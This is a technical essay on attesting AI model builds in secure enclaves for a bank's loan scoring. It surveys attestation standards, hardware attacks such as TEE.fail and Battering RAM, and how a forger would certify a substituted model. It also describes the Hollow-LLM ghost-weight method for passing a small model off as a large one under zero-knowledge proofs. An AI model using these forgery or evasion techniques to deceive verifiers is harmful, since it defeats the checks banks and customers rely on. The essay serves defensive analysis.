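RFC 9334 has a name for the party that publishes expected values, the *Reference Value Provider*, and notes that this is typically a manufacturer. A separate party, the *Verifier Owner*, sets the rules for comparing evidence with those values. The comparison need not be a test of equality. It can also be a range or a list of acceptable values. The bank needs several kinds:

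| Item | Best source of the reference value | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave program's measurement | Whoever reviewed and rebuilt the source | On a short list of approved versions |
| Firmware version | The chip maker | At or above a minimum |
| Checkpoint hash | The bank's risk team | Equal to the hash from the spring |
| Conversion rule | The risk team, after testing | Equal |
| Setup parameters | The public record of the ceremony | Equal |

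The firmware comparison is easy to get wrong. Trail of Bits found that Meta's client did not check the firmware version in AMD's report against the certificate for the key that signed the report.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change the reference values or the comparison rules compromises the whole process. At the bank, that attacker could be an employee who edits the spreadsheet where the risk team keeps its hashes. RFC 9334 gives little guidance on who should publish the values. Reference values were outside the working group's charter when the group wrote the RFC, so a later draft, listed on the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* page, extends it.

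One company can fill several roles. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a commercial service for running language models in enclaves, in which Cohere writes the enclave's software, publishes the expected measurements, and supplies the proxy that checks them on the customer's machine. On AMD hardware, the proxy accepts a new set of measurements only if its signature is valid and tied to a public log. The log makes it harder for Cohere to give one customer a special version without anyone noticing. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a comparable safeguard, in which the user's phone checks the enclave's measurements against a third party's record.

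Cohere acknowledges that attested code "still has to be trustworthy", but argues that customers need not take its word for this because the code is open and anyone can rebuild it. The argument works only if somebody outside Cohere rebuilds it. The bank should ask the scoring firm who has rebuilt the conversion program and where they published the result.

The bank could also leave the comparison to someone else. In what RFC 9334 calls the *passport model*, a verifier checks the evidence once and signs a result that others accept. Cohere's Intel deployments work this way, with an Intel service as the verifier. If a hundred small banks buy scores from the same firm, a regulator could check the certificate for all of them. The banks would then need to trust the regulator's key and competence, which is probably more realistic than expecting each bank to employ an attestation expert.

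### What happens after launch

Premise 4 can fail after the enclave has measured everything correctly. Machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow have had bugs that let an attacker run code, and an attacker who exploited such a bug inside the enclave could swap the weights or overwrite the finished score without changing the measurement.

Chantasantitam and colleagues built EVOLVE to detect such changes in an enclave that serves predictions. It produces a *proof of execution*, an idea from small embedded devices, which shows the client that the requested operation ran and that nothing else wrote to its output. An embedded device can have special hardware to monitor its memory, but a confidential virtual machine has no hardware barrier between the model and any software that monitors it, so EVOLVE has to create one in software.

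Its first component, the *instrumentor*, runs while the application compiles. It replaces every memory write, except those to the stack (a program's temporary workspace), with a request to a monitor. It does the same for every indirect call, a jump whose destination is set while the program runs.

The *monitor* belongs to the virtual machine's firmware, so the launch measurement covers it. It keeps separate areas of memory for the input, the output, four flags and each model. A request then goes as follows:

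1. The client names a model and sends an input and a nonce. The monitor stores the input, gives that model sole permission to write the output, and sets a flag for "begun".
2. As the model runs, the monitor checks where each write is going and which code requested it. It blocks writes to the input, the flags or its own memory. A forbidden write clears the memory flag, and so does a write to the output by any code other than the chosen model or the library it uses.
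3. The monitor checks indirect calls in a similar way, and a forbidden call clears the call flag.
4. When the model finishes, the monitor sets the "finished" flag, puts the input, the output and the flags into the report data, and requests a TDX report.

The client accepts the output only if all four flags equal 1. In the paper's main text, the monitor blocks the wrong code from writing to the output, but in the appendix the write goes ahead. The flag clears in both versions, so the client would reject the result. Only the appendix puts the nonce in the report data, and without the nonce a client could not recognise an old report.

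Chantasantitam and colleagues wrote the monitor's basic checks in F\*, a language for machine-checked proofs. One of them tests whether an address a lies in a section (start ≤ a < end). The proofs cover only these checks and assume that the tools that translate the code are correct.

Under EVOLVE's threat model, the attacker controls the host and can redirect the program or corrupt its pointers from inside the enclave. Side channels, physical attacks and denial of service are excluded, and the chip and its firmware are assumed to be trustworthy. So EVOLVE supports premise 4 but not premises 1 and 2.

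EVOLVE may also fail to detect changes to the weights. The paper says EVOLVE was built partly because weights can be replaced after measurement, but none of the violations it lists is a write to the weights. Unless the weights are in read-only memory, a bug in the chosen model's own code could apparently change them and leave all four flags at 1.

The tests ran forests of decision trees and simple neural networks (multi-layer perceptrons) on five standard datasets. On average, EVOLVE multiplied the time per request by 1.07 for the trees and 2.13 for the networks. The largest multiplier was 3.73, and the largest absolute increase was under two milliseconds. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, and trees make few writes.

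These averages include the roughly 20 microseconds that the virtual machine takes to obtain a report, with or without EVOLVE. For the model's computation alone, the slowdown reached 2.78 times for trees and 6.95 times for networks. However, the timings appear to leave out the time the quoting enclave takes to sign the report. A remote client also has to wait for that signature, so its relative slowdown would be smaller than these averages.

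The scoring firm's loan model is about the right size for EVOLVE. The largest model in the tests took up 29 MB. The prototype runs applications directly on the firmware, without an operating system, and it cannot detect writes that a GPU makes. It therefore cannot yet support large language models.

### One build instead of every answer

An attacker has much less time to break premise 4 when the enclave only certifies a circuit than when it serves every request. The build might take minutes or hours, while a serving enclave runs for months. A serving enclave also needs a network server, code to handle requests from strangers, and often a GPU driver, whereas the build program reads one checkpoint and a few settings and then stops. After the build, the zero-knowledge proof protects each run of the model. If researchers find a hole in the enclave's software in July, the proofs that the firm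 produces for its loans in August are unaffected, provided nobody exploited the hole during the build in April.

But a corrupted build has lasting effects. Suppose the firm scores 3,000 loans in a quarter, spread evenly over about 2,160 hours. An attacker who controls the build for one hour can change the model that scores all 3,000 loans, and every proof will still pass, whereas controlling a serving enclave for an hour would let the attacker change only one or two scores.

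The shorter exposure also helps less if the attacker is the firm itself, because the firm decides when the build happens. If an attack works only one time in a hundred, the firm can repeat the build until the attack succeeds and show the bank only the certificate from that run. This is another reason to have a neutral company host the enclave and record each run.

With Halo2, the bank can ask for the same build on two machines from different chip makers. Key generation uses no random numbers, so both machines should produce the same verification key, and an attacker would have to corrupt both builds in the same way to go unnoticed. With Groth16, the keys differ each time, but the bank can still compare the hashes of the compiled circuits. That comparison would catch altered weights, but not a stolen setup secret. Neither comparison catches a bug in the program that both machines run, so the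 code still needs review.

The overhead of a monitor like EVOLVE's would also be easier to tolerate in a build. At half a microsecond per write, ten billion monitored writes would add about 83 minutes, which would be unacceptable for a single loan decision but tolerable for a build that runs once a quarter. Nobody has tried this, and a circuit compiler would probably need an operating system, which EVOLVE's prototype lacks.

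### Nonces and old reports

A nonce shows that the enclave's report is newer than the bank's request, but the facts in the report may be older. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may collect values long before it signs them, and they make the signer responsible for ensuring the values are still current. If the conversion program kept a list of hashes from an earlier run and signed it again with a new nonce, the bank could not tell from the report.

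Freshness is essential for a live service. Trail of Bits rated its absence in WhatsApp's system as a high-severity problem. Without freshness, someone who had once broken into an enclave and copied its keys could keep presenting the old report after Meta had fixed the vulnerability. Cohere's proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches an encryption key from an AMD machine, while the tokens for Cohere's Intel machines expire within minutes.

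If a program turned checkpoint C into a certain key in April, a build certificate recording this will still be true in ten years, but its signature becomes weaker evidence over time. Someone who steals an attestation key next year can sign a report with any contents, including a nonce the bank sent this year. A bank that stored the certificate before the theft can still rely on it, but one that first sees it afterwards can't tell whether it is genuine. The bank should therefore record the date it received the certificate, and a dated entry in a public log would give other banks the same protection.

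### Genuine reports from another machine

In a *relay attack*, the attacker answers a request for attestation with a genuine report from somebody else's machine. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a typical case, in which an attacker compromises an application, forwards the verifier's request to a second machine that runs the proper software, and returns that machine's answer. A fresh nonce doesn't prevent this, because the second machine signs it.

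*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who reads a client's requests and forwards them to the real service, so the client gets correct answers and doesn't notice. The usual defence is to tie the attestation report to the connection. The paper's system, TLSLatch, attests that the temporary key for an encrypted connection came from inside the protected machine, and it holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds. Cohere instead puts the enclave's public encryption key in the report data, so that only the enclave can decrypt a customer's request.

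It makes no difference to the bank which machine or connection delivers the certificate, because the signed hashes contain everything the bank needs. If the firm forwards the build to another genuine machine with the same program, the resulting certificate is just as good. The firm, however, needs to be sure that its secret checkpoint reaches the right enclave, which is why PREPARE includes an attested public key.

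The bank has to care about who can physically reach the machine. Some published attacks on current enclaves work by attaching a device to the computer's memory, and an ordinary attestation report does not establish who owns the computer or where it is. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's client would accept reports from AMD machines that did not belong to Meta.

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that the organisation running a data centre sign a certificate for each of its processors, using the chip maker's unique identifier. The verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The chip maker's certificate ties each attestation key to one chip, so a key stolen from a machine in the attacker's laboratory would not match a processor on the data centre's list. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's prototype. It does not protect against an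 insider at the data centre. A bank that wants a neutral cloud company to host the build could use this check to see whether the build ran on one of that company's machines.

### The proof for this loan

Because the certificate covers only the build, the bank must check that each proof belongs to the loan in question (premise 8). The score among the proof's public values must equal the score the firm sent. The commitment to the credit file must be the one the credit bureau currently publishes for this applicant, and the bank should get it from the bureau, not the firm.

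If the bank skips the second check, the firm can prove a score from another person's file, or from last year's file, made before the applicant paid off a debt. A nonce would not prevent this, because the firm could make a new proof from either file with any nonce the bank chose.

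## Attacks that forge or misuse attestations

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a false attestation report that passes the bank's signature, hash and nonce checks. In 2025, researchers extracted these keys from fully updated Intel servers with equipment that cost under $1,000. Other attacks read or change an enclave's memory without using the key. The damage to the bank's certificate depends on the type of attack.

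### A leaking enclave and a stolen key

Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, reduce the many designs of enclave hardware to one ideal object with two main operations. *Install* loads a program, prog, and gives it a random identifier, eid. *Resume* runs the program on an input, updates its memory, and returns the output, outp, with a signature:

σ = Sign(msk; idx, eid, prog, outp)

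Here msk is the manufacturer's secret signing key and idx identifies the session. Anyone can check σ with the matching public key. In a circuit build, prog is the conversion program and outp contains the chain of hashes from the checkpoint to the verification key.

In this ideal, outsiders can neither read the program's memory nor alter its execution, and nobody else can sign with msk. Tramèr and co-authors dropped the requirement that memory be secret in their work on "sealed-glass proofs". Pass and colleagues describe this *transparent enclave* as one that leaks the program's entire internal state to the attacker but keeps msk secret. It still supports commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. The prover can run it on their own machine, where the state leaks only to someone who already knows the secret.

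A circuit build can remain reliable despite the same leak. If the weights are public, as in Bionetta, a transparent enclave reveals only what an attacker could already download, and its signed statement is as reliable as before. If the weights are secret and a cloud company hosts the build, the leak could expose the scoring firm's model, but the bank's certificate would still be true. However, if a Groth16 setup runs inside the enclave, leaked setup values would let an attacker forge proofs.

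If the signing key is stolen, the certificate can no longer be trusted, even if the weights are public. The thief can sign any program and any output without running anything, so σ no longer shows that a build took place.

As a simplification, the model has all processors share a single msk. A real chip has its own key, certified by the manufacturer, so someone who steals one chip's key can forge reports only in that chip's name. This doesn't help a bank that accepts reports from any genuine chip, because the thief can buy a machine and needs to break only that one.

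### TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM

Current server enclaves encrypt their memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the traffic between the processor and the memory can't decrypt it directly but can see when a value recurs. For some cryptographic operations, these repetitions are enough to work out the secret key.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues exploited this on servers with DDR5 memory, the current type. Their attack, disclosed in October 2025, requires physical access to the server, control of its operating system, and an *interposer*, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. They built their set-up from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's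 *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists the fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6.

On Intel's chips, the attackers extracted the provisioning certification key, which certifies the quoting enclave's attestation key. With it, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on an unprotected computer. The compromised machine had the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's checks can return. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves, gives the attack time as about 15 minutes. According to the post, one forged TDX report had nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate.

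The forged reports also make unprotected GPU workloads appear protected. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs produce their own attestations, and dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network, relies on these together with TDX reports. Chuang and colleagues forged the TDX report and presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a Jupyter notebook host and a language model front end, then passed attestation while their workloads ran without any enclave. A GPU's attestation therefore adds little assurance when the GPU is linked to the rest of the machine only by a report that the attacker can forge.

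On AMD's chips, the attack leaked data. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys that belonged to software inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a newer AMD feature meant to hide ciphertext from the host. Unmitigated Risk, a site with a timeline of enclave failures, lists TEE.fail as extracting attestation keys from both Intel and AMD, but the researchers claim this only for Intel in their poster. The confusion may come from the phrase "cryptographic keys", which The Hacker News (2025) quotes them using for both vendors. The results differ because of the hardware. According to Sakurai, Intel's SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can observe them in use, whereas AMD's separate security processor signs its reports.

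Two related attacks target DDR4, the previous generation of memory, on third-generation Xeon servers. WireTap, by an overlapping team, also only reads the encrypted traffic. It obtained an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, according to the Ritual employee's post. The researchers used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is an active attack that makes two addresses point to the same place in memory, which gives the attacker read and write access to an SGX enclave. Intel confirms that both methods can give an attacker access to SGX attestation keys.

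Because Battering RAM can write to memory, it could also change a weight during a build. The report would then certify the wrong circuit, even though it was genuine and signed with a key that never left the chip. After BadRAM, an earlier attack of this kind, AMD added a start-up check for duplicate addresses. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, notes that attestation reports show whether this check has run. But Battering RAM creates its duplicates after start-up. To defend against this kind of attack, Intel recommends an optional integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, but does not claim that it stops an attacker who only reads memory.

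### Attacks through software and firmware

CacheWarp, published in 2023, was the first software attack to defeat the integrity of AMD's SEV-SNP, according to Unmitigated Risk's timeline. It uses a faulty processor instruction to undo some of a virtual machine's recent writes to memory. Suppose the conversion program has just written −2 over an older value in the cell for missed payments. If the host could undo that write at the right moment, the circuit would get the older value, and the enclave would sign a genuine report about that circuit. Nobody appears to have tried this on a circuit build.

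CVE-2024-56161, which Google reported in February 2025, affects *microcode*, the low-level program that controls how a processor carries out instructions. AMD signs its microcode updates, but the signature check used an insecure hash, so an attacker who controlled the host could load their own microcode, and the processor could then no longer be relied on to isolate anything.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists further attacks on AMD's confidential virtual machines. StackWarp (2026) can redirect a running guest or corrupt its data. Fabricked (2026) bypasses SEV-SNP's protections by manipulating how data is routed inside the chip during start-up. BadAML (2025) uses configuration tables that the host supplies and the launch measurement leaves out. These tables can contain code, which the guest's kernel runs. The Ritual employee's post notes that Intel's TDX firmware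 can record these tables in a run-time register, but Google's cloud publishes no signed reference values for them.

AMD answered CacheWarp, the microcode flaw and StackWarp with updates that raise the platform's security version number. The bank can then refuse reports from older versions, provided that old firmware can't sign in a newer version's name. AMD uses a chain of hashes to prevent this. In simplified form, each chip has a secret root seed K₂₅₅, and

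Kᵢ₋₁ = Hash(Kᵢ)

Firmware version v receives Kᵥ and derives its signing key from it. An attacker who breaks version 10 can compute K₉ and the values for all earlier versions, but would have to reverse the hash to get K₁₁.

Shen and Qin used software alone to obtain the root seed on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, whereas earlier researchers had needed to disturb the chip's power supply. Anyone with the root seed can compute every key in the chain and forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released, so requiring a minimum version does not prevent forgery.

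AMD replied in April 2026 that no action seemed necessary, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed in a 2021 bulletin. The reply is unconvincing, since the hash chain was meant to stop holes in old firmware from endangering newer versions. As remedies, Shen and Qin mostly propose changes to the chip's permanent start-up code and hardware. A cautious bank should refuse certificates from Milan machines.

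| Attack | What the attacker needs | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail on Intel | Physical access, DDR5 | Nobody has stolen the keys behind the report |
| TEE.fail on AMD | Physical access, DDR5 | The guest's data stay secret |
| WireTap | Physical access, DDR4 | Nobody has stolen the attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Physical access, DDR4 | The key is safe, and the host can't alter enclave memory |
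| CacheWarp | Control of the host | The host can't alter enclave memory |
| CVE-2024-56161 | Control of the host | The processor runs only AMD's microcode |
| Shen and Qin's attack | Control of the host and its firmware, EPYC Milan | The key is safe, and the reported firmware version is true |

### The vendors' threat models

Intel and AMD do not treat the interposer attacks as flaws in their products. Intel says its server memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against an attacker with physical access, so it would not register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the attacks "confirm rather than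 refute" the decision to exclude them.

That position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes enclaves as separating the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine fears a software break-in at the cloud company far more than a technician tampering with the hardware. The cloud company has guards and cameras, and it has little to gain from attacking its own servers.

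If the scoring firm owns the machine that builds the circuit, however, it controls both the chip and the weights. It also profits if the bank accepts a false certificate, perhaps because it wants to replace its model without another review. The vendors' threat model excludes physical attacks, which this firm is best placed to carry out. Chuang and colleagues found that many live applications use the hardware so that nobody has to trust its operator, even though the hardware relies on that operator for physical security. They showed, for example, that a dishonest operator in BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum ecosystem, could read secret settings and trade ahead of users without detection.

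A certificate from a vulnerable machine in the firm's own office is only slightly stronger evidence than the firm's word. It is stronger because forging a certificate takes skill, equipment and probably accomplices, and the forgery would be hard to explain afterwards as a mistake.

Better encryption would remove the conflict. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the ciphertext on every write, which resists these attacks. It supported 512 MB of encrypted memory, compared with up to 1 TB on servers, and Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. A build of the small loan model would probably have fit in that memory. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption on existing server chips.

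### What a forger can certify

Suppose the firm has extracted a key with TEE.fail and wants the bank to accept the harsher model, with its weight of −5 for missed payments, as checkpoint C. The certificate contains six hashes. The firm copies the hash of C from the risk team's records and uses it as the first. It builds the harsher circuit on an ordinary computer and uses the hash of that circuit's verification key as the last. For the other four, it can use any hashes that look right, including those of the harsher weights and circuit. It fills in the report data as an honest enclave would, copies the approved program's measurement into the report, and signs it with the extracted key.

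The firm never had to load checkpoint C, as an honest build requires, because a forgery needs only the checkpoint's hash. Even someone who has never seen the weights could certify any circuit as C. From then on, the firm can make valid proofs with the harsher model.

The forger can also backdate the claim, for example by signing a report in September that contains a nonce the bank sent in April. Some enclaves can read a trusted clock, which Pass and colleagues also model, but the clock doesn't prevent backdating because the forger can use the stolen key to sign any clock reading.

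The firmware version in a report doesn't reveal a forgery either. On AMD's chips, an attacker who steals the seed for one firmware version can derive the seeds for all older versions, and can therefore sign a report that appears to come from older firmware.

### When a timestamp preserves a certificate

A dated entry in a public log rules out backdating only if the entry contains a hash of the attestation report, nobody can rewrite the log, and the entry was made before anyone obtained the key of the chip that signed the report. Nobody could have forged the report before then, so it is genuine even if someone steals the key later.

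| What happened | Does the log entry help? |
|---|---|
| The bank logs the report in April, and a thief takes the key in June | Yes |
| A thief takes the key in March, and the firm logs a forged report in April | No, because anyone can log a forgery |
| The firm logs only the verification key's hash in April | No, because the entry doesn't link the key to C |
| The host alters the build in April, and the bank logs the report that day | No, because the report is genuine but wrong |
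| The firm runs the log | No, because it can backdate the entry |

The bank knows T but can only estimate K. An attack's publication date is too late an estimate, because the researchers had working keys before they told anyone, and others may have found the method earlier. TEE.fail became public on 28 October 2025, so a certificate logged that September is probably safe if the machine was in a guarded data centre, but doubtful if it was in the firm's office. For EPYC Milan, the first flaw in the chain appeared in a 2021 bulletin, so the bank can hardly rule out an earlier key theft by someone who controlled the machine's firmware.

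A log entry made before the attestation key is stolen also protects the proofs that the firm makes after the theft, because those proofs don't use the key. If an enclave attests to every answer instead, the answers it gives after the theft have no such protection. The advantage lasts until the firm retrains the model, when it needs a new certificate from hardware that nobody has broken.

The bank must also adapt its checks to old certificates, because one check rejects any report whose certificate chain contains a revoked key. If Intel revokes the chip's key in July, a genuine certificate from April fails that check. The bank therefore needs a rule that accepts reports logged before the key could plausibly have been stolen, and it should keep the certificate chain and revocation list as they stood in April.

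### Revocation and firmware recovery

After a software flaw is found, the vendor can publish new firmware, move the chips to new keys, and tell verifiers to reject the old version. This works for flaws such as CacheWarp, as long as the bank enforces the new minimum firmware version. The update does not repair a certificate that an attacker corrupted earlier, so the firm should repeat any build it made on vulnerable firmware.

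New keys also don't protect against an interposer, which could extract them from the same machine. Revocation stops one chip's key from being used, but only after someone learns it was stolen. If a firm secretly forges one certificate a year, the key it uses may never be revoked. Sakurai points out that vendors can be slow to revoke a key even after a report, which is one reason to let the organisation that runs a machine withdraw its own endorsement.

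Intel also offers a factory reset that gives a platform a new identity, so reports forged under the old identity no longer match a current endorsement. A data centre could reset machines on arrival in case somebody attacked them in transit. A reset doesn't help if the scoring firm owns the machine, because the firm can extract the new keys in another 15 minutes.

### Several vendors, several operators

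The bank could require reports from two chip makers for the same build. With Halo2, both machines should produce the same six hashes, so if they used the same nonce and label, their 64 bytes of report data would be identical. A forger would then need a key from each vendor. If the bank estimated a 5% chance that each machine's key had been stolen, and the thefts were independent, the chance that both had been stolen would be 0.25%.

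Two machines are not independent if the same firm owns both. A firm with an Intel server and an AMD Milan server could use published attacks on both. Pairing the Intel server with a recent AMD chip would be better, because TEE.fail did not obtain AMD's attestation key from such a chip, but a later attack could. Having different companies operate the machines is safer than only buying them from different vendors.

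*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that adding operators improves integrity but weakens confidentiality, because one honest operator is enough to expose a different result, while any operator can leak the secret. For a firm with secret weights, two operators are probably a sensible limit. That limit doesn't apply to public weights, but the bank could then also repeat the build itself.

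### Location checks and Proof of Cloud

The remaining defence is to verify that the machine is somewhere the firm can't reach. Sakurai proposes using the data centre's list of its own chips. Several other schemes exist, which differ in who vouches for the machine and how the bank checks it.

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, which supplies a special signing key to a registered cloud company | Covers only AMD chips, and in practice only cloud companies |
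| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner, who signs its identifier | Covers only Intel chips |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a separate security chip or its virtual equivalent | Adds that component to what the bank must trust |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations that keep a joint public registry | Registration can involve witnesses on site and needs a majority vote |

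Intel's scheme became usable only recently. The Ritual employee's post describes the scheme's tools as unreleased, but Sakurai reported in September 2026 that Intel ships them with its attestation software. An endorsement shows only who claims the machine. If the scoring firm signed it, the bank should reject the certificate.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes Data Center Execution Assurance, a system that compares the measurements in a TDX report with those recorded by a *trusted platform module*, a security component that the cloud company certifies. If the measurements match, the report and the module's record come from the same physical machine. This prevents an operator from combining a report from one machine with a cloud certificate from another. According to the paper's timings, as cited by Sakurai, the module takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to sign,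 which hardly matters for a quarterly build. If an attacker breaks the link between the report and the module, the bank is left with an ordinary attestation report.

Such evidence is not yet standard. According to the Ritual employee's post, Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a virtual machine runs in its cloud, but Google's cloud had no equivalent for TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machines when the post appeared. Google publishes its virtual firmware, so someone could run the same firmware at home and get an attestation report that looks just like one from a Google data centre.

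All these checks move trust to the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues defend this by arguing that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking its own machines. Their argument is persuasive when the company has no interest in the bank's loans, but weaker when the company certifies a model it sells, because it is then no longer a neutral third party.

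A location check also does little against software attacks. Shen and Qin's attacker needs control of the host and its firmware but doesn't have to open the case. A scoring firm that rents a whole physical Milan server might have that control if the cloud company's safeguards don't stop a tenant from replacing the firmware. Any key the firm stole would belong to a chip on the approved list.

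## Which weights, as against how they were made and what they are worth

The bank knows exactly which numbers its certified circuit contains if nobody has stolen a key, the enclave ran the published program correctly, and the proof system is sound. Even then, it doesn't know how much of the model is useful, what data produced the weights, or whether they lead to good lending decisions.

### A small model inside a large one

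*Hollow-LLM Attack* describes how a provider could sell a small language model as a large one. The provider publishes the architecture of a large model and commits to secret weights for it, chosen so that the large model gives exactly the same answers as a much smaller one. It then answers customers with the small model. If a customer demands a proof, the provider makes one for the large model, and the proof passes because the answers match. The proof system works as designed, and the provider never breaks its commitment.

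The paper calls the filler *ghost weights* and gives two ways to construct them, neither of which requires any training.

One way is to add layers that do nothing. A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of blocks. Each block adds something to the values that pass through it, turning x into x + F(x). If every weight in F is zero, the block adds nothing. A score of 9 would still be 9 after a hundred such blocks, although the model would look a hundred blocks deeper.

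The other way is to add width by copying values. If the loan model received its three inputs twice, as (10, 4, 15, 10, 4, 15), the firm could halve every weight and get the same score:

2 × (1.5 × 10 − 1 × 4 − 0.5 × 15) + 2 = 9

A transformer also normalises its values at each block by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Copying the full list of values changes neither the mean nor the standard deviation, so each copy behaves like the original. The ghost weights keep the copies separate, and the last layer averages them or uses only one. Copying fails in transformers that mark word positions with fixed sine waves, because the circuit computes those waves from the declared width and they don't repeat from copy to copy. Many newer models mark positions in ways that allow copying, and adding layers works in both kinds of model.

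In the experiment, a model with six blocks and a width of 512 posed as one with 12 blocks and a width of 1,024, which has about eight times as many weights in its blocks. The table gives times relative to the small model, declared honestly:

| | Reading the prompt | Generating text | Making a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, declared as small | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small model, declared as large | 1 | 1 | 4.81 |
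| Real large model | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.74 |

The dishonest provider spends 58% less time reading prompts and 68% less time generating text than one that runs the large model, but saves no time on proofs. The attack therefore saves the largest share of time when customers rarely ask for proofs, because proving an answer takes far longer than producing it. These times come from one desktop processor and 64-token prompts, so they are weak evidence of the savings on a commercial model.

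The conference reviewers who accepted the paper doubted that providers would have much reason to exaggerate a model's size. Customers judge a model by its answers, so a large exaggeration might arouse suspicion and a small one might earn little. The paper argues that modest exaggeration could still be profitable for a provider with many customers, but it measures neither the profit nor the risk of detection. The reviewers' doubt is convincing in the bank's case, because the bank buys credit scores and has no reason to pay by the number of weights. The attack matters more to buyers of a language model whose price depends on its size. These buyers can easily misunderstand what a proof covers. The paper quotes glossaries from two cryptocurrency companies, Ledger and CoinGecko, that suggest these proofs verify a model's size.

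### Who chose the hash

The attack assumes secret weights with no outside reference. *Hollow-LLM Attack* excludes models with public weights, models tied to a known reference, and systems that use attested hardware. Whether an enclave certificate puts the bank outside the attack's reach depends on where the checkpoint's hash came from.

The certificate helps if an independent examiner recorded the hash, because a hollow checkpoint substituted after the bank's spring examination would have a different hash and fail the comparison. If the checkpoint was already hollow in the spring, the risk team could have seen the blocks of zeros in the file. Even if the team missed them, the results of its accuracy tests would still be correct for that model, and the bank would be wrong only about the model's size.

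The certificate doesn't help if the firm supplied the hash itself, because the enclave would load the hollow checkpoint, build the circuit from it and sign a true statement about both.

The enclave could also inspect the weights during the build. It can read them directly, so searching for blocks of zeros would take little computation, whereas adding such a check to a zero-knowledge proof would make the proof take much more. The published program would have to include the search, and the signed list its result. But a provider who knows the check can design weights to pass it. For example, one block could add 5 to every value and the next subtract 5, so a score of 9 would become 14 and then 9 again. Neither block consists only of zeros, and switching off either one would change the answer, but together they leave the score unchanged. The paper concedes that ruling out every possible set of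 ghost weights may be very difficult.

Computing every answer inside an enclave would remove the saving, provided the measured program carries out the whole declared computation, including the zeros. But the bank would then lose the advantage of using an enclave only once per model.

Writing the weights into the circuit as constants might happen to expose some hollow models, those whose weights are mostly zero. A compiler that leaves out multiplications by zero would produce a much smaller circuit than the declared architecture suggests, and a verifier could notice this because a Halo2 verification key includes the size of the grid. The provider could avoid this by using a compiler that keeps the zeros, unless the enclave's published program specifies the compiler.

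### Signing the training run

To learn where the weights came from, the bank needs evidence from before the checkpoint existed. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, describe a system that trains a model inside an SGX enclave and signs a statement with four hashes:

- the training data
- the model's architecture
- the training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data
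- the finished model

As in the circuit build, the program hashes each file while reading it into memory. The verifier keeps a list of approved enclave programs and the kinds of statement it accepts from each. For example, it doesn't accept a statement about a training run from an enclave approved only for computing dataset statistics.

Signed statements can be combined when they contain the same hash. Suppose one enclave signs that a dataset with hash D has certain proportions of men and women, and another signs that training on D produced a model with hash M. The bank can conclude that the model was trained on data with those proportions. If M is also the checkpoint hash in the circuit certificate, the statements link the training data to the proof for a particular loan. The same method can link a test result to M.

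This could help answer the lawyer's question about postcodes. Duddu and colleagues let a developer add a new kind of statement by writing a Python program, so the enclave could list the dataset's columns and sign the list with D. The list would show whether a column is named "postcode", but not whether the number of the applicant's nearest branch served the same purpose.

Hashing and signing add little to training time if the firm already trains in an enclave. Asokan's slides on this work, *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, report increases of between less than 0.01% and 0.32% for models with about 12,000 to 14.7 million weights. The smallest model used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, a task much like the scoring firm's. The percentages compare training in an enclave with and without hashing and signing,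 so they leave out the slowdown from the enclave itself.

SGX is too slow for large language models, so a related group built *PAL\*M* on TDX and a confidential GPU. This is the system that timed the quantisation of Llama-3.1-8B. In its training test, hashing and attestation added 0.01% to the running time when the dataset fitted in protected memory and 5.66% when it stayed on disk. A dataset on disk is harder to protect because the operator controls the disk and training reads the records in random order. *PAL\*M* therefore uses a hash that it can update one record at a time, in any order, with the same result. The hash doesn't record the order in which training used the records, although this order also affects the weights. Asokan notes that the system works with only one processor and one GPU, so it can't cover a training run spread across many machines.

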